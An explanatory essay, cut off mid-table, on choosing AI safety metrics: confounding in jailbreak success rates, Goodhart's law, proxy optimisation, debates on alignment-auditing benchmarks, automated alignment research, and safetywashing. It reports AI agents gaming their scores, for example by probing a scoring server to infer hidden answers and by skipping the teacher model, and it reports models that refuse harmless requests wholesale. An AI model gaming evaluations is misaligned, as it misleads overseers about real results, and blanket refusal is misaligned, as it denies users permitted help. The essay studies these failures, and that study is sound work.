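# Choosing outcome metrics for AI safety progress: confounding, targets set in advance, and the gap between tests and real use

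## Metrics, targets and confounding: what the words mean

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or behaviour their developers never intended. People who work in the field, fund it or regulate it judge its progress by numbers such as scores on standard tests, counts of incidents and the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. These numbers are easy to produce but hard to interpret. A score can improve because systems have become safer, but also because the test has become easier, the models have seen the questions, or different people ran the test. Much of the work of choosing a metric is finding out what besides safety could change it.

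People who evaluate public programmes separate inputs, outputs and outcomes. In AI safety, the inputs are money, researchers' time and computing power. Outputs are what the work directly produces, such as papers, new tests and filters that block dangerous answers. Outcomes are the results that justify the effort, such as fewer people harmed, or safeguards that hold when somebody attacks them. A field can publish twice as many papers without changing its outcomes.

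A metric is a procedure for turning observations into a number. Its definition has to cover the data, the scoring rule and the test conditions, since changing any of them can change the number. An outcome metric measures a result that people care about, rather than effort or output. Many outcomes in AI safety are hard to measure directly. Nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard deterred, for example, and the worst feared harms have not happened. The usual metric is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome, as test scores stand in for knowledge in schools. A target is a value of a metric that someone sets before the result is known and attaches a consequence to.

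GO Lab, a research centre at the University of Oxford that studies contracts that pay for results, warns that practitioners use "outcome", "measure" and "target" almost interchangeably. Its guide distinguishes them with a school example, in which better learning is the outcome, a test score is the measure, and 95 points out of 100 is the target. The guide also shows how a plausible proxy can mislead. Fewer hospital admissions may mean that patients are managing a chronic illness well, or only that waiting lists have grown.

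### Three uses, and what a mistake costs

The lowest-stakes use of a safety metric is to track a score from one model to the next and look closer if it moves. A higher-stakes use is to trigger safeguards. When a model reaches a threshold that the developer set in advance, the developer must add protections or stop. A funder can also tie payment to a metric by promising a prize to whoever brings a score below a stated value.

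The same measurement error does more harm when more depends on the result. A wrong point on a trend line wastes some attention, and the next measurement may correct it. When a threshold decides whether a model is released, an error can put a dangerous model into use or delay a harmless one for months. When the result decides whether a funder pays, an error can send money to work that achieved nothing, and the funder may be unable to get it back.

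Attaching a consequence to a metric also makes error more likely, because it gives people a reason to influence the number. The social scientist Donald Campbell held that the more heavily decisions rest on a social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, a blog post on management, therefore recommends keeping several overlapping measures, retiring and replacing them regularly, and responding to a bad reading with an investigation rather than a high-stakes action. This advice suits a manager who is free to investigate before acting, but it is less useful to a funder who has promised to pay when a metric reaches a set value, or to a developer who has promised to stop when one does.

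### One number, several explanations

Suppose that in January a developer gives a team of testers 200 requests that its model should refuse, such as a request for help with a phishing site, and the testers try to get the model to answer each one. They succeed with 80, an attack success rate of 40%. In spring the developer installs new safeguards. In July testers try again with the same 200 requests and succeed with 20, or 10%. The developer announces that its model is four times as safe.

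Better safeguards would produce that fall, but so would a leak of the 200 requests into the training data between the two tests. In that case, the model may have learned to refuse those requests and close variants, while attackers with new requests still succeed as often as before.

A new model's attack success rate may also fall because the model refuses far more requests of every kind. A model that answers nothing has a rate of zero. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most studies of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse) treat refusal and safety as the same thing. They also reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Of the ten under "political activities", they found one that a model clearly couldn't comply with under OpenAI's usage policy, seven that were borderline and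 two that were plainly fine. On a set like that, a model can improve its score by refusing legitimate requests.

The attackers may also have become weaker without becoming less skilled, for example because they were allowed fewer attempts. Suppose the model did not change and each attempt on a request has an independent 10% chance of success. Testers allowed five attempts per request will succeed on 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of requests, while testers allowed one attempt will succeed on 10%. A change in the number of attempts allowed could therefore explain the whole fall from January to July.

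Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival, both against the same Llama 2 model from Meta. The 89% came from drawing 392 answers per request and keeping the most promising one, while the 31% came from a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. They also sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though that study used a somewhat different judge.

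Judges matter too. Somebody, often another program, has to decide which attacks succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, then the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the true success rate is 10% in both months, a January judge that correctly labels every success but also labels a third of the failures as successes will give a reported rate of 40% (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓), while a flawless July judge will give 10%. Reported rates can differ even when a judge is equally accurate on two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected reported rates are 60% and 46%.

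Human readers can determine whether the judge explains the difference between the two months by rescoring a sample of answers from each. Three more measurements would distinguish between the other explanations.

| If the fall came from | July's model, fresh requests, July's testers | Harmless requests that July's model refuses | January's model, July's testers and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards | about 10% succeed | as many as before | about 40% succeed |
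| Leaked requests | about 40% succeed | as many as before | about 40% succeed |
| Blanket refusal | about 10% succeed | many more | about 40% succeed |
| Weaker attackers | about 10% succeed | as many as before | about 10% succeed |

Real results would be harder to interpret, because several causes can act at once. The fresh requests also have to be as hard as the old ones, or a difference in results could be due to difficulty.

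January's 40% is the baseline, the earlier level against which the developer measures change. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the cause under study. In this case, it is the rate July's testers would have reached if the developer had left the safeguards alone. People often use the baseline in place of the counterfactual, but the two can differ widely. Suppose July's testers attack January's model and succeed with 15% of the requests. The safeguards then account for 5 points of the fall from 40% to 10%, and the change in testers accounts for the other 25. In outcome contracts, results that would have happened anyway are called "deadweight", according to GO Lab, and payers usually estimate them from a comparison group that did not receive the service. AI developers have an advantage because they can keep the old model and test it again, whereas a school can't retest last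 year's pupils as they were then.

A confounder is an outside factor that affects both the supposed cause and the metric, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of the cause. For example, a launch date might force a developer to install new safeguards and also cut testing from two weeks to two days. Testers would then find fewer successful attacks after the safeguards were installed, even if the safeguards did nothing. General capability may also be a confounder, since a more capable model may score better on safety tests for reasons that have little to do with safety work.

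Leaked requests and blanket refusal both weaken construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists its parts. Face validity means that the test looks right at first sight, and content validity means that the tasks cover all the important aspects of the thing measured. Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity concern whether results correlate with tests of similar things, and only with those. An attack rate that mostly tracks how often a model refuses harmless questions lacks discriminant validity, because it correlates with a different property. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark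 result as if it were the ability itself, which makes these checks easy to skip.

### Goodhart's law

In the invented case, the number could mislead even if nobody tried to push it down. Pressure to lower it makes the problem worse. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

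Regressional failure occurs when a metric equals the goal plus random error, so that picking the highest score selects for luck as well as for a good result. Say a developer builds fifty versions of a safeguard, each of which lets through 10% of attacks in the long run, and tests each on 200 attacks. By chance alone, the best-looking version will let through only 5% to 6%, and on new attacks it will go back to 10%. Some of this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric, but a second, independent test will show how large the error was.

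Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings to predict which answers people will like. This helps at first, but with further training the language model produces answers unlike any the raters saw, and the predicted rating keeps rising while the real quality drops. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that found this pattern. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, where the relation can break sharply with little or no warning.

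Causal failure occurs when the person using a metric changes it in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' marks raises their scores without teaching them anything. The equivalent in AI is training a model on the test items. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the evaluation then measures interpolation within known data, and a good score is no longer evidence of performance in new conditions.

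Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. If a buyer promises a contractor a bonus for any attack rate under 10%, the contractor can earn it by hiring beginners as testers. Of the mechanisms, this one is closest to Campbell's warning and grows most directly with the size of the reward.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections are fair as points about history and classification, but the distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. A second test exposes a lucky result, but it doesn't help against a contractor who controls that test too. In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that caution can handle the regressional and extremal kinds, provided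 nobody optimises without limit on a fixed metric. He thinks causal mistakes are harder to handle, and expects them to surface when systems go into full use rather than in limited tests.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

Not every proxy is harmful. Neth, a philosopher, asks under what conditions maximising one leaves people worse off, and begins with a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In that model, the value of a state of the world depends on many features, but the proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, and getting more of one feature means giving up some of the others. Maximising the proxy therefore pushes every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on those features could have raised the score instead. Blanket refusal, for example, can result when a developer minimises only the attack rate, because that proxy leaves out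 usefulness.

Whether maximising a proxy is bad overall depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, two goods x and y count equally, resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising it leaves x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each. Neth's condition, called Actual Balance, holds when some feature outside the proxy is above its minimum today and every attainable state in which that feature fell to its minimum would be worse than the present. Where the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually does harm. The result does not specify when the harm begins, so it is compatible with Neth's milder suggestion that proxies may be fine for people who do not optimise too hard.

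Statistical work reaches a similar conclusion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between metric and goal takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if goal and gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the correlation between metric and goal fades among the top scores but the goal keeps improving, a case they call benign. If extreme gaps are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from the gap. In one of their examples, where large gaps also tend to go with small values of the goal, pushing the metric drives the goal to its minimum.

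The most pessimistic results concern very powerful optimisers. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. An AI system values the other three exactly as people do but rates the crash highest, so it would pass a check that tolerates disagreement on one setting in four. They prove that where people regard no state as perfect, only complete agreement rules out every such case. The proof shows that a catastrophic proxy can pass such a check, but does not estimate how likely one is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable maximiser of a proxy brings disaster unless the proxy is specified in astronomical detail, but that an agent of limited capability can use a rough proxy and still improve on the present.

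The useful advice in this literature for someone choosing a safety metric is to test a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a correlation in ordinary data does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. Neth also considers the simpler rule of stopping when things get worse. To follow it, people must be able to tell that things are getting worse and that the optimisation, not some unrelated event, is the cause. The same difficulty arises with the developer's 10%.

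## Does safety research need shared numbers?

Without an agreed metric, researchers can't easily tell whether a method works or whether this year's results improve on last year's. Safety researchers disagree about whether a shared number that everyone tries to raise would solve this. Some expect it to speed up the work, while others expect it to draw people, especially newcomers, towards whatever is easy to measure. Since 2026, researchers have also gathered some experimental evidence by having AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and acts by itself) do safety research with a score to guide them.

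### The case for a number that goes up

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) complains that alignment researchers don't know what they are doing or how to tell whether it is working. He contrasts them with researchers in three neighbouring fields. Designers of model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for a given amount of computing power. Performance optimisation specialists try to make systems run faster. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, try to raise the average reward in standard test environments. Marks grants that someone could cheat on any of these metrics, but sees little sign that it matters in practice. In his view, researchers in these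 fields know what their job is because they agree that improving the number is probably progress.

An alignment researcher has no such short answer when asked about the field's goal. Marks invents a conversation in which an outsider keeps guessing at it. The outsider first suggests stopping jailbreaks, which is not quite right, and then curing sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, which is only a test case for a more general solution. Marks thinks this vagueness makes it hard to recruit people and to see which approaches deserve more money. He also thinks it leaves a few senior figures, who disagree with one another, to steer the field by opinion.

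His remedy applies to one specialty, alignment auditing, in which an investigator examines a model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviors. Researchers can make this a game by planting a flaw in a model, which is then called a model organism, and seeing whether an auditor finds it. A human auditor can play each game only once, because they then know the answer. Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built AI agents that can play it repeatedly, so researchers can add or remove a tool and compare win rates. He proposes that auditing researchers should build tools that raise the agents' win rate on a standard set of games.

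Model diffing, for example, is a family of techniques for finding how two versions of a model differ. Its developers might test a technique by running it on some models and judging whether the output looks right. Under the proposal, they would give it to an auditing agent and see whether it helps the agent discover problems more often, such as when training on insecure code has also made a model misbehave in other ways.

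Marks hedges these claims heavily, and claims only that the win rate has the right shape for a progress metric. When he wrote *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, only one high-quality environment existed for open-ended audits, and his team had used it both to tune and to test its agents, which he calls "a massive no-no". He also worries that tools proven only on planted flaws would fail on flaws that arise naturally, and suggests testing auditors on released models with known faults, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

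An older argument for safety benchmarks, standard tests with comparable scores, is that they give people an incentive to work on safety. Benchmarks are common in machine learning but were long rare in safety work. Some safety researchers argued that building them would attract effort, since a public score gives rival teams something to beat and lets outsiders see who is ahead. Whoever defines the metric also influences what many other people work on. Supporters knew about Goodhart's law, but argued that it calls for a variety of objectives and checks on whoever pursues them, and does not make every objective useless. This kind of competition can work even if the competitors don't care about safety, but for the same reason, nothing in it will correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

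### The case for understanding first

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who replied under Marks's essay, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that the greatest advances replace the concepts a field uses to frame its questions. A score defined in the old concepts can't measure such an advance. Ngo argues that predicting which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would solve was about as hard as producing the theory. If physicists after Galileo had settled on some numbers to raise, they would have lost most of what followed, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. Ngo also blames chasing scores for the alignment problem, since machine learning has produced capable systems without deep explanations of how they think.

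Ngo sees most of the problems Marks lists as signs of health. He thinks newcomers to a confusing field should be unsure what to work on. He considers judging the quality of research the core skill of a scientist, and he wants junior researchers to develop it by trying to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, instead of optimising other people's proxies. He thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they confuse and mislead people.

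Marks replied that he strongly agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, and that the same is true of badly chosen concrete problems. He said he had proposed one metric for one specialism, after long thought about it, and had not called for progress metrics in general, which he doesn't expect would go well. He also argued that the best way to prove an insight is to solve a problem that nobody else can. Physicists in 1945 showed that their ideas about the atom were sound by producing a bigger explosion per gram than their predecessors would have thought possible.

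The remaining disagreement between Ngo and Marks is narrower than the opening exchange suggests. It concerns whether auditors' win rate is a good metric, though Ngo raised no specific objection to it, and whether anyone yet understands alignment well enough to propose a good one. Ngo expects ready-made proxies to be bad "by the nature of the problem", while Marks thinks auditing, at least, is far enough along to have a good metric. Marks also mentions the possibility that progress metrics are always harmful, but doubts that Ngo believes this.

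Other commenters discussed the win rate itself. Fabien Roger expects most auditing techniques to score close to 0% or 100% on any one model organism, and to score very differently on the next. If he is right, an average would hide most of what matters, and the valuable work is building organisms that defeat existing methods. Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern is that the games will not resemble the misalignment he most fears. Current models conceal secret aims poorly, so testers can often expose them by probing their behaviour, but he doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. Realistic games also take a long time to build. Marks estimates that one model organism took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thinks he could now make another in 1.5 to 3.

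Another comment on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* distinguishes between using a metric to guide research today and using it to measure the danger once a dangerous system exists. A win rate on planted flaws could guide research well and still be worthless for measuring danger, because a dangerous system might try to defeat the measurement.

### Nine agents and one score

Automated research partly tests these views. AI agents don't plan careers or defer to senior figures, but they can try a method, read the score and try again hundreds of times. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported an agent that lowered the measured rate of failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

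Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The metric is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

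The best possible score is the one the same student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student could reach 80%, a student score of 75% gives a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents had the test questions without the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so in effect they were optimising their test score.

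Testing the methods on new tasks is a fairer check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, showed a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored a PGR of 0.78, so it is unknown how the best method would perform at that scale. They suspect that they applied the method too crudely, and also note that agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they are given.

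The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or changed one prediction at a time and used the score to work out hidden answers. The researchers had foreseen none of this, but they caught and disqualified these entries. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited quirks in the data also scored well on unfamiliar kinds of test questions, so those questions alone would not have exposed them.

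### Ten failures and several benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. In the first version, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version calls the benchmarks "pre-specified" instead, which is a sensible change because people choose the benchmarks.

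For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitoring program screened out methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

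The researchers scored each method on each benchmark by what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third gets 20%, where an ordinary average would give 60%. They disqualified any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

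Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each of 30 proposals, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers, but the 20% is an average over human proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

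This comparison is confounded because the agents saw their scores and tried again, about 150 times per failure, while the human researchers submitted a proposal and never learned its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest, and they add that the best of 150 noisy scores will be too high. The result is weak evidence about whether agents are better researchers than people, but it fits Marks's view rather well, since the side that could iterate against a score won every time.

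### Measures the agents had not optimised

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and for all ten failures the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. But each hidden benchmark closely resembled the visible ones and tested the same mechanism. For power seeking, the agents optimised scores on some text adventure games, and the researchers checked the result on other games from the same collection. A model that has learned not to lie under pressure might still lie when told to, and the hidden test for deception was not designed to detect that.

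A more demanding check used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with another to draw out bad behaviour. The selected methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure, and did so again when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri's auditor and judge, the agents and the monitor were all Claude models, so they may all have missed the same things.

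For two failures, the researchers also ran Petri on methods from different places in the ranking. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came by the middle of the ranking. At the bottom, a method with a slightly positive score on the deception benchmarks made the model more deceptive than no training did. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for why there was so little further improvement above the middle: the benchmarks may be unable to guide further progress, the small models may already be about as safe as they can get, or improvement may continue too slowly to detect with four methods per failure.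 They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

The number of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to optimise, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it but only 2% on a second benchmark, and it widened the gap by 12% on a third. Teams that optimised a single jailbreak benchmark hardly changed the average score on three others. Blanket refusal also raised scores on single benchmarks. On one of them, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 29%. Some rejected models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests. These results are the best evidence for Ngo's warning about bad metrics, because each team raised its score but learned almost nothing about the failure itself.

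Even the full set of checks missed some drops in performance. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The disqualification rule didn't catch this because, with so few test questions, it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Here Sonnet 5 optimised Petri scores directly and the researchers used Petri for the comparison, so the result does not show whether the gains would hold on any other measure.

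### Where the judgement goes

After the weak-to-strong experiment, the newsletter Import AI (2026) suggested that people's only meaningful remaining role in such work was to propose research directions. Wen and colleagues had found that agents progressed much faster when each began from a different, loosely worded direction. Chen and colleagues then ran 30 trials in which agents began from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own. The agents had a good score to optimize, and the two groups showed no measurable difference in performance.

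People had still done the judging earlier, when they chose the ten failures, inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark by hand, and decided which capabilities to protect. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Marks and Ngo could both welcome that conclusion, since designing such an evaluation takes the kind of understanding Ngo wants researchers to have.

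The agents' discoveries look more like engineering than like the science Ngo has in mind. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods were versions of one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues forced the agents to be more original, the winning method for power seeking did much better under Petri, but the one for sycophancy did worse. Neither experiment could have shown a conceptual breakthrough, because it would have appeared only as a higher score. Wen and colleagues themselves worry that if agents optimise outcomes alone and their ideas become too hard for people to check, science will be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing".

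Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that success on such problems will extend to the rest of the field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where they may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Raising a benchmark score is a crisp task, but deciding what the score implies about a more capable model is fuzzy, and so is combining many results that may all be wrong because they share assumptions. Human judgement on such questions is often systematically flawed. An agent trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the errors they are least likely to catch, so its work could lead people to conclude confidently but wrongly that a model is safe, even if the agent is not trying to deceive them.

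Their argument is also a problem for Ngo, who expects researchers who follow their own judgement to learn from reality when they are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues agree that most sciences have corrected their mistakes through repeated testing, but they point out that nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous system to see what it does. Researchers would therefore lack this observation, which they need most, even if they rejected proxies.

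## Safety scores that rise with general capability

Chen and colleagues could attribute a safety gain to their agents because they compared each trained model with the same model before training. Developers more often compare a new model with last year's. The new model has usually had more data and computing power as well as more safety work, so a better safety score may only reflect its greater general capability, the common factor that explains most differences between models on ordinary ability tests.

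Some researchers conclude that a safety metric should track something that scaling, the training of larger models on more data, does not improve by itself. Their argument is partly that companies already have strong reasons to make their models more capable, so money that others spend on usefulness might only replace what companies would have spent anyway. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments and foundations to favour alignment work with a high ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. The ratio is for ranking projects, and a funder with a large budget would eventually fund those with a low ratio too.

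Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) turned this view into a statistical test in *Safetywashing*. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, and they don't think it requires bad faith. People tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety work, and researchers applying for grants have an incentive to describe ordinary projects as safety. A company under public pressure may pick the numbers that make it look responsible.

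### A capability score for each model

The method starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each ability test. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests of skills such as school mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, separately from 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users. They rescaled each column to an average of zero and a variance of one so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate.

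They then looked for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If zᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on test j, the model's capability score is

capabilityᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂,

where the weights w make the variance of this score as large as possible while their squares add up to 1. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variance in test results among chat models and 78% among base models, because most ability tests put the models in much the same order. Among chat models, the score ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. One of the researchers, who posts as adamk, suspects that a plain average of the tests would have led to very similar conclusions.

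Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders. This correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Where a high score on a test meant more danger, they reversed the score, so a positive correlation always means that more capable models look safer. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.82, and the ability tests in the study correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. The results were similar in most areas when they replaced the capability score with an estimate of the computing power used in training.

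### Which scores follow capability

About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The table shows a selection. For the two calibration rows, the correlation is with accuracy on the same questions instead of the capability score.

| What the test covers | Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.64 | 0.79 |
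| Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Ruthless choices in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| Social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| Calibration, by Brier score | MMLU | 0.99 | 0.96 |
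| Calibration, by root-mean-square error | MMLU | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.93 | −0.88 |

More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure how a model behaves. Scores on older robustness tests also rose with capability, while scores on jailbreak tests did not. Ren and colleagues set out the verbal arguments for and against most of these areas of research and found them a poor guide to the results. They warn against relying even on their own distinction between knowledge and behaviour without first measuring the correlation with capability.

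A single benchmark can contain both kinds of test. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous half, the text does not contain the answer, so a stereotyped guess reveals bias. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so the questions test reading. Among chat models, scores on the ambiguous half correlate with capability at −0.37, and scores on the reading half at 0.77. The BBQ paper presented the reading half as a comparison, but Google reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

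Calibration is the clearest case of a scoring rule that lets capability in. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it comes to

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A strong model is right 90% of the time but always says 99%. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is much better, at 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The root-mean-square calibration error uses only the first term, so it correctly ranks the weak model as better calibrated, at 0 against 0.09. Ren and colleagues want designers to build this kind of separation into their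 benchmarks. They think the alternative, a convention of comparing safety methods only on the same model, would break down once a benchmark became popular.

Ren and colleagues (2024) don't consider tests of weapons knowledge, such as WMDP, prone to safetywashing, because more capable models get worse safety scores on them. But these scores still mostly measure capability, with the sign reversed, so a weak model looks safe on WMDP without any safety work. A companion essay, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), limits its argument to benchmarks that researchers try to improve. It excludes diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached some level of ability. Scores on a diagnostic test of a dangerous ability should rise with capability.

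### Subtracting what capability predicts

The correlation describes a benchmark, but judging a single model requires estimating the score that its capability alone would have produced. Suppose five models take two safety tests, A and B, and the best-fitting straight lines for their scores are 40 + 5 × capability on test A and 30 + 5 × capability on test B.

| Capability | Test A | Line for A | Difference | Test B | Line for B | Difference |
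|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 45 | +2 | 34 | 35 | −1 |
| 2 | 49 | 50 | −1 | 42 | 40 | +2 |
| 3 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | 59 | 60 | −1 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| 5 | 67 | 65 | +2 | 56 | 55 | +1 |

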